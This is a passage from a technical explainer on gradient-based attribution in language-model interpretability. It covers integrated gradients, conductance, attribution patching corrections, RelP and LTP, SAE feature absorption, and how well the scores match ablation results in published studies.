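conductance of y ≈ Σ_{k=1..m} (∂F/∂y at step k) × (y at step k − y at step k−1)

One series of runs gives the conductance of every unit in every layer, whereas straight-line IG needs a separate series for each layer. The network itself also computes every hidden state on the curved path, although from artificial inputs. But researchers can't choose the baseline for each hidden unit, because it is the value the unit takes on the baseline input.

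In an experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues, gradient times activation predicted the effect of removing a single filter (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) better than conductance did. For each image, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and compared the change in the output with several scores. The correlation with the ablation effects was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, and 0.07 for activation alone. They had expected gradients to do well, since removing one filter is much like taking a gradient. The reference values also differed, because the ablation set a filter to zero, while conductance compared it with its value on the baseline image, which need not be zero.

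Dhamdhere and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they used the scores to choose filters for a classifier. Classifiers with five filters averaged 69% accuracy using conductance and 57% using gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the gap was smaller, at 88% and 84%. This test measures how well the filters distinguish types of images, not how much the original network depends on them.

Shrikumar and colleagues found that IG and the gradient score were about equally accurate when neurons were removed in groups, where IG might be expected to have an advantage. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they reset the 10% of neurons furthest from their baseline values and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. The average error in the first convolutional layer was 458 for IG and 457 for the gradient score, and in the second it was 256 and 255. Completeness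 guarantees a correct total only when every neuron moves to its baseline, so it doesn't apply here. They caution that the two methods won't always do equally well, because the gradient score fails when a unit has saturated. Neither study used a language model.

### What a score of zero means

If changing a feature has no effect on F anywhere along the path, its IG score is exactly zero, because all the slopes in the average are zero. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove this in *Null importance* and point out that the reverse doesn't hold. A feature that does affect F can also score zero if its positive slopes on one part of the path cancel its negative slopes on another.

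Integrated gradients (IG) can give a score of 0 to a feature that the output depends on. An example is the function a₁(2a₂ − 1), with both activations at 1 and both baselines at 0. Along the straight path from the baselines to the activations, increasing a₁ lowers the output while a₂ is below 1/2 and raises it after that, so the average slope for a₁ is zero. IG therefore gives a₁ a score of 0 and a₂ a score of 1, even though removing a₁ at the actual activations lowers the output from 1 to 0.

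A score can also miss an effect that occurs off the path. In the earlier example of min(a₁, a₂) with activations of 1 and 3, IG gives a₂ a score of zero because the slope for a₂ is zero at every point on the path, not because of cancellation. Yet removing a₂ takes the output from 1 to 0. The guarantee still holds, but it covers only states on the path, and ablating one feature produces a state outside it.

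The sensitivity property does little to prevent this inside a language model, because it guarantees a nonzero score only when a single feature differs from the baseline. On a real prompt, hundreds of features differ.

Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish between a feature that has no effect on any input, one that has no effect near the current input, and one whose slope is zero at exactly that input. A gradient score of zero for an active feature shows only that the slope is zero at that input. An IG score of zero doesn't show even that, and it doesn't show that ablating the feature would have no effect. Averaging absolute scores over many prompts reduces the risk of missing a feature that matters, because scores with opposite signs no longer cancel between prompts, but gradients can still cancel along the path within each prompt. A low IG score is therefore a reason to test other features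 first, but not enough to classify a feature as incidental.

### Integrated gradients between features

IG can also measure how much one feature influences a later one. The target F is then the later feature's activation instead of a logit. Each later feature needs its own series of gradients, but the scores include the nonlinear processing between the two layers. Attribution graphs avoid this nonlinearity by replacing MLPs with transcoders and freezing attention.

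In 2024 Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues used this method to map entire networks in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They rotated each layer's activations into a new set of directions, which they used as features instead of SAE features. There were at most as many directions as the layer had dimensions, and they dropped any that hardly varied or had no effect on the next layer. They chose the rotation to make connections between layers as sparse as possible, then used IG to measure those connections. They chose IG partly because it gives consistent results when the same activations are described in different coordinates. IG follows a straight line, which stays straight under a linear change of coordinates, while a path that switches on one coordinate at a time can change.

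To summarise a connection over a dataset, they took the root mean square of its scores. Like taking absolute values, this keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the results no longer add up to the later feature's activation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also simplified their calculation to a single gradient. They treated each layer's fixed offsets as part of its input, so that zero input gave zero output. If a layer's only nonlinearity is ReLU, halving the entire input then halves the output. The slope is therefore constant along the path, so the gradient at the end is enough. They found this a good approximation for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and used it throughout.

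In the toy network, this rewriting replaces the constant in b = ReLU(2a − 1) with a second source c, which has a value of 1, so b = ReLU(2a − c). With a baseline of zero for both a and c, b is on for the whole path. IG then gives 3.2 to a and −1.5 to c. These still add up to 1.7, but a gets the same score as with the plain gradient. The shortcut is exact for this baseline, but the baseline also removes the model's own constant, which ablating a would leave in place.

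The method worked on two small networks, a transformer trained to do modular addition and an image classifier. It isolated features more relevant to the computation than those found by principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation. On the language models GPT-2 Small and TinyStories-1M, the connections remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models. It failed mainly because it didn't find good features, so the result isn't strong evidence against using IG to measure connections.

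*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) applies IG to connections between SAE features. It introduces a benchmark for how few connections between two SAEs are enough to preserve a model's output. The benchmark scores each connection using a zero baseline for all features and a five-step sum, then combines the scores at 576 sampled points by root mean square. It keeps only the strongest connections and measures how far the output distribution moves from the original. Repeating this with different numbers of connections gives a curve, and a smaller area under the curve means fewer connections are needed.

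Most of the experiments used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Fillingham and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with two kinds designed for sparser connections. Jacobian SAEs, which add a training penalty on the derivatives between features, had a smaller area in the two middle layers and a larger one in the first and last. Staircase SAEs, a new design, let each layer reuse the features of all earlier layers. In the main result, Staircase SAEs reduced the area by 60% across MLP blocks and 63% across whole transformer blocks.

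Those percentages are for the area divided by the number of possible connections, which is much larger for Staircase SAEs. Without this division, Staircase SAEs were clearly better only in the first block and often worse after that. In GPT-2 Small, the reported improvement was 39%, but the undivided area was larger than for ordinary SAEs in all three layers tested, so the whole improvement came from dividing by twice as many possible connections.

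SCALAR relies on IG to rank the connections. If IG scores an important connection too low, SCALAR removes it too early, so the SAEs appear to need more connections than they do. Fillingham and colleagues found almost identical scores with different random samples, which shows that the ranking is stable but not that it is correct. The SAEs are another possible source of error. They keep only the K strongest features, so a feature's activation jumps from zero to a positive value when it enters that group. Gradients don't capture these jumps, so IG's completeness property can fail when such a feature is the target, even with very many steps.

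### The cost compared with a single gradient

For a logit, IG with m steps takes about m times as much compute as the gradient score. Ten steps need ten forward and backward passes, which cover every feature in one layer. Straight-line IG on every layer of a 26-layer model takes 260 passes in each direction, but each can start at the layer it scores, so the total compute is equivalent to roughly 130 full passes in each direction. Conductance needs only ten passes in each direction for the whole model. By comparison, ablating features separately would take 30,000 runs for one layer in the earlier example of a 100-token prompt.

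Shrikumar and colleagues measured running times of 14 seconds for the gradient score, 564 seconds for IG with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds for IG with 100 steps. The difference between the methods is smaller than these times suggest, because their IG code processed one image at a time. Using ten times as many steps only roughly doubled the running time, so much of the 564 seconds was probably overhead.

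Scoring connections between features takes much more computation. In SCALAR's small model, an ordinary SAE has 512 features. With five steps and 576 points, scoring those features against a single logit takes 2,880 gradients, while scoring every connection from them to the features of another such SAE takes about 1.5 million. Because the model is so small, a full set of scores for its four layers still took no more than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. For GPT-2 Small, where a pair of ordinary SAEs has about 600 million possible connections, Fillingham and colleagues had to use fewer steps and sample fewer points.

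## Where gradient scores give the wrong verdict

A gradient score can be near zero for a feature that drives the output, or too high for one that only activates. The first error is harder to catch because researchers rarely ablate features at the bottom of a ranking. Integrated gradients correct some of these errors but introduce another, because they use gradients from states that the model never produces.

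### Saturated attention

An attention head divides its attention among tokens with the softmax function, which is nearly flat when one token gets almost all or almost none of the attention. If a feature changes the attention score of only one token, that token's share p follows a sigmoid curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with slope p(1 − p)

Suppose that an attention head's score for a token, relative to the combined scores of the other tokens, is z = 7 on the actual prompt and would be −2 without a certain feature. The token gets 99.9% of the attention with the feature and 11.9% without it, a drop of 0.88. The slope at z = 7 is only 0.0009, so multiplying it by the change of 9 in z predicts a drop of 0.008, about a hundred times too small. The feature determines where the head attends, yet its gradient score through this head is close to zero.

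The same curve can also inflate a score. If z were 0 on the actual prompt, the slope would be 0.25, and the gradient-based estimate would be that removing the feature lowers the attention by 2.25, while the real drop would be 0.5.

Kramár and colleagues found the first kind of error in Pythia-12B. They used the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" and took replacement activations from the same prompt with "Beijing" in place of "Barcelona". Attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects when patched. Replacing these queries and keys often changed the attention a lot, as we would expect from saturation.

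Their repair computes the softmax step exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. It puts in the new query or key, recalculates the head's attention weights, and then computes

corrected score = Σ over attention weights (new weight − old weight) × dF/d(weight)

In the example above, this would use the true drop of 0.88. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes, and on the Barcelona prompt it accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

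Kramár and colleagues designed the correction for queries and keys, not for SAE features. A feature in the residual stream can change the queries and keys of every later head, so extending the correction to features would require recalculating the attention weights separately for each one. Integrated gradients don't need this extension because they measure the slope at intermediate points. If only this feature changes, a five-step sum gives a drop of 0.76.

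MLPs can saturate too. A unit that is firmly off has a slope near zero, so a feature can get a gradient score near zero even if removing it would switch the unit on. For connections into an MLP, Kramár and colleagues propose a similar fix, which estimates the change in the unit's input and then recalculates the unit's output.

### Paths that nearly cancel

The gradient adds up all the paths from a feature to the output. If large positive and negative paths nearly cancel, a small percentage error in one of them can be as large as the whole sum. Kramár and colleagues use a ratio to find components at risk:

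direct-effect ratio = size of the direct effect / size of the total effect

If a feature's total effect is 1 and its direct effect is 5.35 times as large, its indirect effects must add up to −4.35. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effects by 23%, they come to −5.35 and cancel the direct effect, so the score is zero. When the ratio of direct to total effect is 12.2, an error of 9% is enough to bring the score to zero.

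Both ratios come from neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had ranked much too low on the Barcelona prompt. The median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77, so these two were unusually prone to cancellation. A third badly ranked neuron had a ratio of 0 because it had no direct effect. Its indirect paths may have cancelled each other, but the ratio doesn't measure that, so this case is weaker evidence for the explanation.

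The repair for cancellation is GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then combines the results:

GradDrop score = (1/(L − 1)) × Σ over layers |score with that layer blocked|

Suppose a neuron in a 36-layer model has an estimated direct effect of 5.35 and an estimated effect of −5.35 through layer 20. The two cancel, so the ordinary score is zero. Blocking layer 20 leaves 5.35, and blocking any other layer still gives zero, so the GradDrop score is 5.35/35, or about 0.15. This is well below the true effect of 1, but it may rank the neuron high enough for someone to test it. Kramár and colleagues evaluated their methods only by ranking and didn't check whether the estimated sizes were right.

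GradDrop can also overrate incidental features. If a feature's paths really cancel, as in the earlier network where the logit was a − b, blocking one path makes the feature look important. Kramár and colleagues argue that such large overestimates should be rare because they require a lot of cancellation.

The extra backward passes are most worthwhile for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem. For large sets of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the attention correction alone for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. GradDrop is less necessary for methods that score each connection separately, because the opposing paths appear as separate connections.

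### Normalisation

Normalisation layers divide the state by a measure of its size. Removing a feature therefore takes away its own contribution and also changes the number that divides everything else.

Suppose the state is (4, 3) and the model divides it by its length, 5. The logit is the first coordinate of the result, 0.8. For each of three features, the table compares the effect of removing it with two estimates of that effect.

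| What the feature writes | Effect of ablation | Gradient score | Score with the divisor held at 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (4, 0) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| (0, 3) | −0.20 | −0.29 | 0 |
| (0, 0.3) | −0.029 | −0.029 | 0 |

The gradient gives the first feature only about a third of its true effect. Increasing this feature a little raises the first coordinate but also lengthens the state, and the larger divisor cancels much of the gain. Holding the divisor constant gives the right score for this feature, but it gives zero to features that affect the logit only by changing the divisor, like the other two. For the smallest of them, the ordinary gradient is almost exact.

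Kramár and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by analysing a model that only normalises its input. Holding the divisor constant works better when the change turns the state by more than 60 degrees, unless the new state is much longer than the old one. It often works worse when the change is small. This favours using the ordinary gradient for single SAE features and holding the divisor constant when replacing the whole state. They didn't test this in a real language model.

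### RelP: replacing the slopes on the backward pass

A more recent method holds the divisor constant at every normalisation layer and also changes several other derivatives. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of explaining predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the parts of each layer in turn, aiming to keep the total the same throughout.

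The formula is that of the gradient score, with a coefficient ρ_i in place of the gradient:

RelP score of feature i = (a_i − a_i') × ρ_i

To get the coefficients, one runs an ordinary backward pass but treats certain quantities as constants:

| Part of the model | What it computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / σ | The divisor σ |
| GELU or SiLU activation | x × s(x) | The multiplier s(x) |
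| Attention | Weighted sum of values | The attention weights |
| Gated MLP | x × g | Half of the product |

Linear layers can keep their usual derivatives, or use variants that reduce noise or emphasise positive contributions. The forward pass doesn't change, and the method needs one backward pass, like attribution patching.

RelP makes the backward pass steadier, as its rule for activation functions shows. GELU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. At an input of −1 this multiplier is 0.159, so the output is −0.159. The slope there is −0.083, because GELU dips below zero and then rises back toward it as the input becomes more negative. Multiplying the input by the slope gives a contribution of +0.083, although setting the input to zero would raise the output by 0.159. RelP uses the multiplier instead of the slope and gets −0.159, the exact contribution for a reference of zero.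 Because the multiplier is always positive, RelP also avoids the sign errors that the slope can introduce in one layer and pass to every score below it.

The rule for gated MLPs prevents a different error, double counting. These MLPs multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If the quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but gradient times activation gives each one 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient, so each gets 3 and the total is 6. Without this rule, ten such products in a row, each multiplying the previous result by itself, would inflate the total by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In a real model, the residual stream and normalisation limit the inflation but don't remove it.

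But RelP doesn't fix every failure. Like attribution graphs, it leaves out a feature's effect on where the model attends, which the attention correction was designed to recover. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report smaller improvements for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and suggest that attention may need more careful rules.

Thresholds also remain a problem for RelP. When a ReLU unit is on, its multiplier is 1, the same as its slope. In the toy network with b = ReLU(2a − 1), RelP with ordinary linear rules therefore scores feature a at 3.2, as the gradient does, although ablation gives 1.7.

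The main experiments in *RelP* compare the method with ordinary attribution patching and integrated gradients, but not with the corrections of Kramár and colleagues. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed the same method at about the same time and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The method selected better sets of components than ten-step integrated gradients in almost every setting, but SAE features in the residual stream were an exception. RelP therefore looks like a good replacement for gradients when scoring neurons, but the case for using it on residual-stream features is weaker.

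### Redundancy and self-repair

The failures so far make a score disagree with ablation. When later layers compensate for a missing feature, ablation itself may give a misleading picture of what produced the answer. Consider a feature a with a backup that switches on only when a is low:

logit = a + ReLU(0.9 − a)

At a = 1 the backup is off, and the whole logit comes from a. The gradient score is 1. Setting a to zero switches the backup on, and the logit falls only to 0.9, so the ablation effect is 0.1. Integrated gradients also give 0.1 if a is the only feature that changes.

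The two numbers measure different things. The feature supplied the answer on the original run, but the model could have done almost as well without it. Under the definition of a functional feature used here, the gradient score overrates a feature that is close to incidental. Someone who wants to know how the model actually reached its answer would say instead that ablation underrates a functional feature.

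Redundancy can also hide features from both measures, as in the earlier example min(1, a₁ + a₂).

Kramár and colleagues accept that compensation may cause false negatives. Their tests don't count these, because they compare every score with single patches. They suggest that GradDrop partly helps, because one of its backward passes blocks the layer that compensates. This can work only if the compensation already affects the gradient. In the example above, the backup is off, so blocking it changes nothing.

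They also offer a check for important components that a ranking has missed. It patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and, for each component, compares the results from subsets that include it with those from subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect still missing. The check assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, which backups violate. In their experiments, each component had a 1% or 3% chance of being in a subset. If two features matter only when both are ablated, with a joint effect of 1, each would have an average estimated effect of 0.01 or 0.03. To find such a pair, one has to suspect it and ablate both features together.

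### States that the model never produces

The states on the path of integrated gradients may never occur in real text, but the model's response to them still affects the scores.

Suppose that two features are always both fully on or both off in real text, and that the logit is 2a₁(1 − a₂), so a₁ raises the logit unless a₂ is on to block it. On real text the logit is always zero. With both features on and a baseline of zero, ablation and the gradient both give a₁ a score of 0. Integrated gradients give a₁ a score of 1 and a₂ a score of −1, because the path passes through states that never occur in real text. Halfway along it, both features are at half strength, the blocking is incomplete and the logit is 0.5. The scores still add up to the correct total of zero, so the completeness check passes. Using more steps doesn't help either, because it only makes the average along the same path more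 accurate.

Ablation can have the same problem. Removing a₂ alone raises the logit to 2, which makes a₂ look important, but a₁ never appears without a₂ in real text. Arora and colleagues mention this risk for zero ablation, and evaluate their main results by setting components to their average values instead. Kramár and colleagues take every replacement from a run on another prompt, so each is a value the model has produced. But putting one activation from a Beijing prompt into a Barcelona prompt still creates an unusual combination.

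Some evidence suggests that unusual replacements don't ruin the gradient estimate. When Kramár and colleagues took the replacement activations from unrelated text, attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the components with the largest patching effects. But the estimate and the patch use the same replacement values, so their agreement doesn't show that either describes the model's normal behaviour.

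RelP takes all its slopes from the actual run, so it doesn't need the path between the two states. But those slopes belong to a simplified version of the model, so RelP introduces a different approximation.

### Faults in the dictionary

Even an exact score can mislead if the features don't match the concepts the model uses. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on tokens starting with S. It looks like a fairly good detector, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A feature that fires on variants of "short" fires instead.

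Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. The "short" feature's decoder direction is only weakly aligned with the starts-with-S direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature's is. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the starts-with-S component from its decoder direction, ablating what remained of the feature had no significant effect.

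The sparsity penalty encourages absorption because every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. An SAE could represent the two facts with two features, each with an activation of 1, or with one feature that writes the sum of both directions. If the directions are perpendicular and decoder vectors have length 1, using one feature lowers the total activation from 2 to about 1.4 and reconstructs the state just as well.

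Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, a four-feature SAE recovered them perfectly. When one concept occurred only alongside a more common one, the common concept's feature stopped firing when both were present, and the rarer concept's feature wrote both concepts' directions.

On the word "short", the starts-with-S feature is inactive, so with a baseline of zero its gradient score, IG score and ablation effect are all zero. These scores are correct for the feature, but they don't show that the model ignores the first letter. The attribution goes to the "short" feature instead, and its label gives little indication that it carries first-letter information. No change to the backward pass can fix this. Comparing the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the full state, can reveal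 where a feature fails to activate, if one already knows which concept to look for.

Feature splitting is less harmful. In one layer-0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Each can get an accurate score on its own tokens. But if half the prompts use each form, averaging over all prompts halves both scores, so both features might miss a cutoff that a single combined feature would pass. Adding the scores of related features in the same layer solves this, provided one can identify them.

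The reconstruction error can also contain information the model needs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the SAEs of Marks and colleagues to look for features involved in subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged the model's performance, while removing the MLP and attention errors did less harm. Arora and colleagues avoid both absorption and reconstruction errors by scoring the model's own MLP neurons, though a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

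### Two ways of measuring absorption

To measure how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues needed to know which feature the model relied on when the expected one failed to fire. Their original procedure has four steps:

1. Find the feature, or group of split features, that best detects a given first letter.
2. Collect tokens on which all of these features stay off but a linear probe correctly identifies the letter.
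3. Estimate the effect of ablating every SAE feature on those tokens, using the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters.
4. Count a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect is at least slightly aligned with the probe (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter. The third step uses integrated gradients only to avoid the computation of ablating each feature separately.

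By this measure, absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Chanin and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then attention has copied the first letter to the final token, so changing the original token has little effect, whatever its features represent.

The SAEBench benchmark uses a later measure that needs no interventions. It splits the state's component along the concept's direction into contributions from separate features, and checks whether one unexpected feature dominates. In a self-published post, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026), Jakub Dvořák compared this projection measure with the ablation measure on a different concept, whether a word starts with a capital letter. The projection measure found absorption in 12% of 130 cases, compared with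 3% for random directions. The ablation measure found none in 727 tokens for Gemma 2 2B or in 273 for Gemma 2 9B.

The larger model answered correctly 91% of the time, so the zeros don't seem to come from an inability to do the task. The ablation measure also worked at that layer, since it still detected absorption for first letters at a rate of 4.5%. However, the 12% result is only marginally above chance, as its 95% confidence interval of 8% to 19% slightly overlaps the 1% to 8% for random directions. Dvořák also points out that the comparison covers only one concept with enough data, one family of models and one type of SAE.

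The original definition, from Chanin and colleagues, counts a case only when one feature's effect is clearly larger than all the others. If several features share the information about capital letters, the count is zero even when the expected feature failed to fire and others took over its role. The zeros are therefore good evidence that the model doesn't rely on a single substitute feature here, but they don't show that the dictionary represents capital letters properly.

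The ablation measure also depends on how well the model does the task. On the first-letter task, Dvořák's measured absorption rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection measure stayed at around 60%. The ablation measure can't detect that a dictionary has absorbed a concept if the model can't use that concept for the task. Most of what researchers know about absorption still comes from spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a new SAE design, also tests for absorption and splitting on the first-letter task.

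## How well the scores match measured interventions

To find out how often the scores are wrong, researchers compute them, intervene on the same units and compare the scores with the measured effects. Published correlations between the two range from about zero to 0.9, partly because the studies compare different things.

### What a fair comparison needs

The score and the intervention should use the same output, prompts, tokens and reference value. A mismatch in any of these can make a correct score look wrong, as when someone computes scores from a mean baseline but checks them by setting features to zero. The score should also fit the type of intervention, since gradient times activation estimates the effect of ablation, while the gradient alone suits steering.

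Scores can also have the right signs and order but the wrong size. If three features have measured effects of 4, 1 and −0.5, scores of 8, 2 and −1 are each twice the measured effect. Correlations don't detect this error, because rank (Spearman) correlation compares only the two orders, and ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1 whenever one set of numbers is a positive multiple of the other. Testing size requires the differences between the scores and the measured effects.

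Inactive features can make a poor score look good. Suppose that 10 of 20 features are off. With a reference of zero, their scores and ablation effects are all zero. Even if the scores of the other 10 are unrelated to their effects, the rank correlation of the absolute values over all 20 features is about 0.86. This correlation reflects only the difference between active and inactive features, which the activations already show. A fair comparison therefore also includes a test on the active features alone, and a check of whether the score predicts effects better than activation strength does. It also needs enough features, because two unrelated rankings of only 20 features have a correlation beyond ±0.45 about one time in twenty.

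### Four scores for sentiment features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared four scores on the same SAE features. They ran sentences from movie reviews through GPT-2 Small, with an SAE of 32,768 features on the residual stream at layer 7. They then trained two classifiers, or probes, on the feature activations at the last token to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. The MLP probe has one hidden layer and uses only the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences. The linear probe was right 76% of the time and the MLP probe 74%.

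The first score was SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide an output among features, with a set of background examples as the reference. The second was integrated gradients with 50 steps, and the third was the gradient score. These two used each feature's average over 100 training sentences as the baseline. The fourth was the feature's weight in the probe.

All four scores explain the output of the probe. Their gradients never pass through GPT-2's later layers, so the scores are not total logit attributions. The interventions changed features inside GPT-2 and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The experiment therefore tests whether scores from a probe predict effects on GPT-2's logits, which they may not do because a probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 itself doesn't use.

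In the main test, Xie and Al-Moubayed steered each of the 116 features at the last token and averaged the results over sentences. The table gives two rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects, one ignoring signs and one including them.

| Probe | Score | Ignoring signs | With signs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | SHAP, IG and gradient score | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
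| MLP | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| MLP | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| MLP | Gradient score | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. None remained significant when the researchers repeated the analysis with ten random samples of 20 features each. When they steered the features at every token instead of only the last one, the correlation for integrated gradients with the MLP probe fell from 0.28 to 0.15, so matching the token positions affected the result.

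The near-zero correlations with signs look like a serious failure, but for the linear probe they follow largely from the averaging. If v_i is the probe's weight for feature i, then SHAP, IG and the gradient score all reduce to

average score of feature i = v_i × (average a_i in the test sentences − average a_i in the background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. The weight v_i alone did predict the direction of the effects, with a correlation of 0.41. It is the probe's gradient, which is the right quantity for steering. The result is a reason for caution about averaging signed scores around a mean baseline, but only weak evidence that integrated gradients get the direction wrong on a single prompt.

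In a second test, Xie and Al-Moubayed examined single prompts. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest SHAP scores on that sentence and the 20 with the largest average scores, and ablated them one at a time. They then compared how well the two sets of scores predicted the size of the effects.

| Probe and features compared | Scores for that sentence | Average scores |
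|---|---:|---:|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear, active candidates only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| MLP, all candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| MLP, active candidates only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

When all candidates were included, the scores for the individual sentence seemed far better than the average scores because many features with high average scores are inactive in any given sentence, and ablating them does nothing. Among active features, the advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the MLP probe. The sentence scores carried some information beyond activity, since a weak correlation of 0.15 to 0.18 remained after controlling for activation strength. They also predicted the direction of effects better than the average scores did, but mainly because the average scores tended to have the wrong sign. The sentence scores' correlations with the signed effects were only 0.14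 and 0.09. The reference values didn't match in this test either, because the scores were relative to an average and the ablation set features to zero.

The researchers also created cases with a known cause by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or adding a clause such as "it was awful" to a neutral sentence. SHAP ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones 79% of the time for added words and 52% of the time for deleted ones, where 50% is chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. Position may also matter, because they computed the scores at the last token, and an added word is right next to it, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence.

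### Why agreement between methods proves little

Attribution methods can agree with each other without closely matching measured effects, although researchers sometimes find such agreement reassuring. With the MLP probe, the rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and the gradient score, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and the gradient score. In the main steering test, none of the three had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured effects. With the linear probe, the three methods agreed perfectly, but only because their formulas are the same in that case.

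Methods can agree because they share an error. All three explained the same probe with nearly the same baseline, so if GPT-2 doesn't use what the probe uses, they are all wrong in the same way. In the earlier toy network, the gradient score and RelP agree exactly, but both are almost twice the ablation effect.

Disagreement between total logit attribution and integrated gradients is more informative than agreement, because at most one of two different scores can equal the feature's ablation effect. Features on which the methods disagree are therefore good ones to ablate. A score that differs from the ablation effect isn't necessarily wrong, because integrated gradients and ablation measure different things when several features change together.

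### Attention heads in Llama 3.1

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) checks a new attribution method, LTP, against exact patching of every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is practical because there are only about a thousand heads. Like RelP, LTP needs one forward and one backward pass and replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones. It starts from the answer's unembedding vector and carries it back through the layers. Unlike RelP, it also follows the routes through queries and keys, so it can attribute influence to a component for changing where the model attends. It takes a weighted average of the routes to avoid counting the same influence several times. By default, the value route in each head has a weight of one half, and the query and key routes have a weight of one quarter each.

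Jantsch and colleagues compared the LTP score of all 1,024 heads with the effect of patching each head. They used 200 indirect object identification prompts, in which the model has to name the right person, such as Alice or Bob.

| Comparison with patching | Result |
|---|---:|
| Pearson correlation, all heads | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation, all heads | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation, heads with a clear effect | 0.905 |
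| Same sign, heads with a clear effect | 100% |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 70% |

About 900 of the heads had almost no effect, and their order is probably mostly noise. This explains why the rank correlation over all heads is so much lower than the Pearson correlation, which depends mainly on the few heads with large effects. The figure of 0.905 makes the scores look better than they are, because it covers only heads that patching had already shown to matter and so leaves out any head with a high score and no effect. Someone who has only the scores can't tell which heads those are. The overlap of the top 20 is a better guide for that person, and 6 of those 20 heads were different.

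These results don't carry over directly to SAE features. A head's output is a much larger part of the state than one feature, so a linear approximation may work better for features. But a single dictionary can have more than ten times as many features as this model has heads, and probably an even larger share of them have no effect. Jantsch and colleagues also don't report the same correlations for other attribution methods, so the test doesn't show that LTP matches patching more closely than an ordinary gradient does.

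A separate test compared methods by ranking all heads and MLP neurons, removing or keeping growing numbers of the top ones, and measuring the model's confidence in the right answer. The score is the average confidence with only the top components kept, minus the average with them removed, both as percentages of the full model's confidence. On factual prompts, LTP scored 123.5 and attribution patching scored 81.4. On the name task the difference was small, at 86.9 to 84.4. A score above 100 means that the model was more confident with only some of its components than with all of them, because LTP had given low ranks to components that reduce confidence in the right answer.

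### Integrated gradients and RelP in circuits

That last test judges a ranking by what happens to the model when many components change at once. Most comparisons of attribution methods now work this way. They use the top-ranked components as a circuit, a small part of the model that should produce the behaviour by itself, and replace everything else with reference values. If m(C) is the output with only the circuit C intact, m(M) the output of the full model and m(∅) the output with everything replaced, then

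faithfulness of C = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A faithful circuit scores 1. Many studies also compute the same ratio for the model without the circuit and call it completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients. The ideal value for this ratio is 0, which means that the rest of the model can't perform the task without the circuit.

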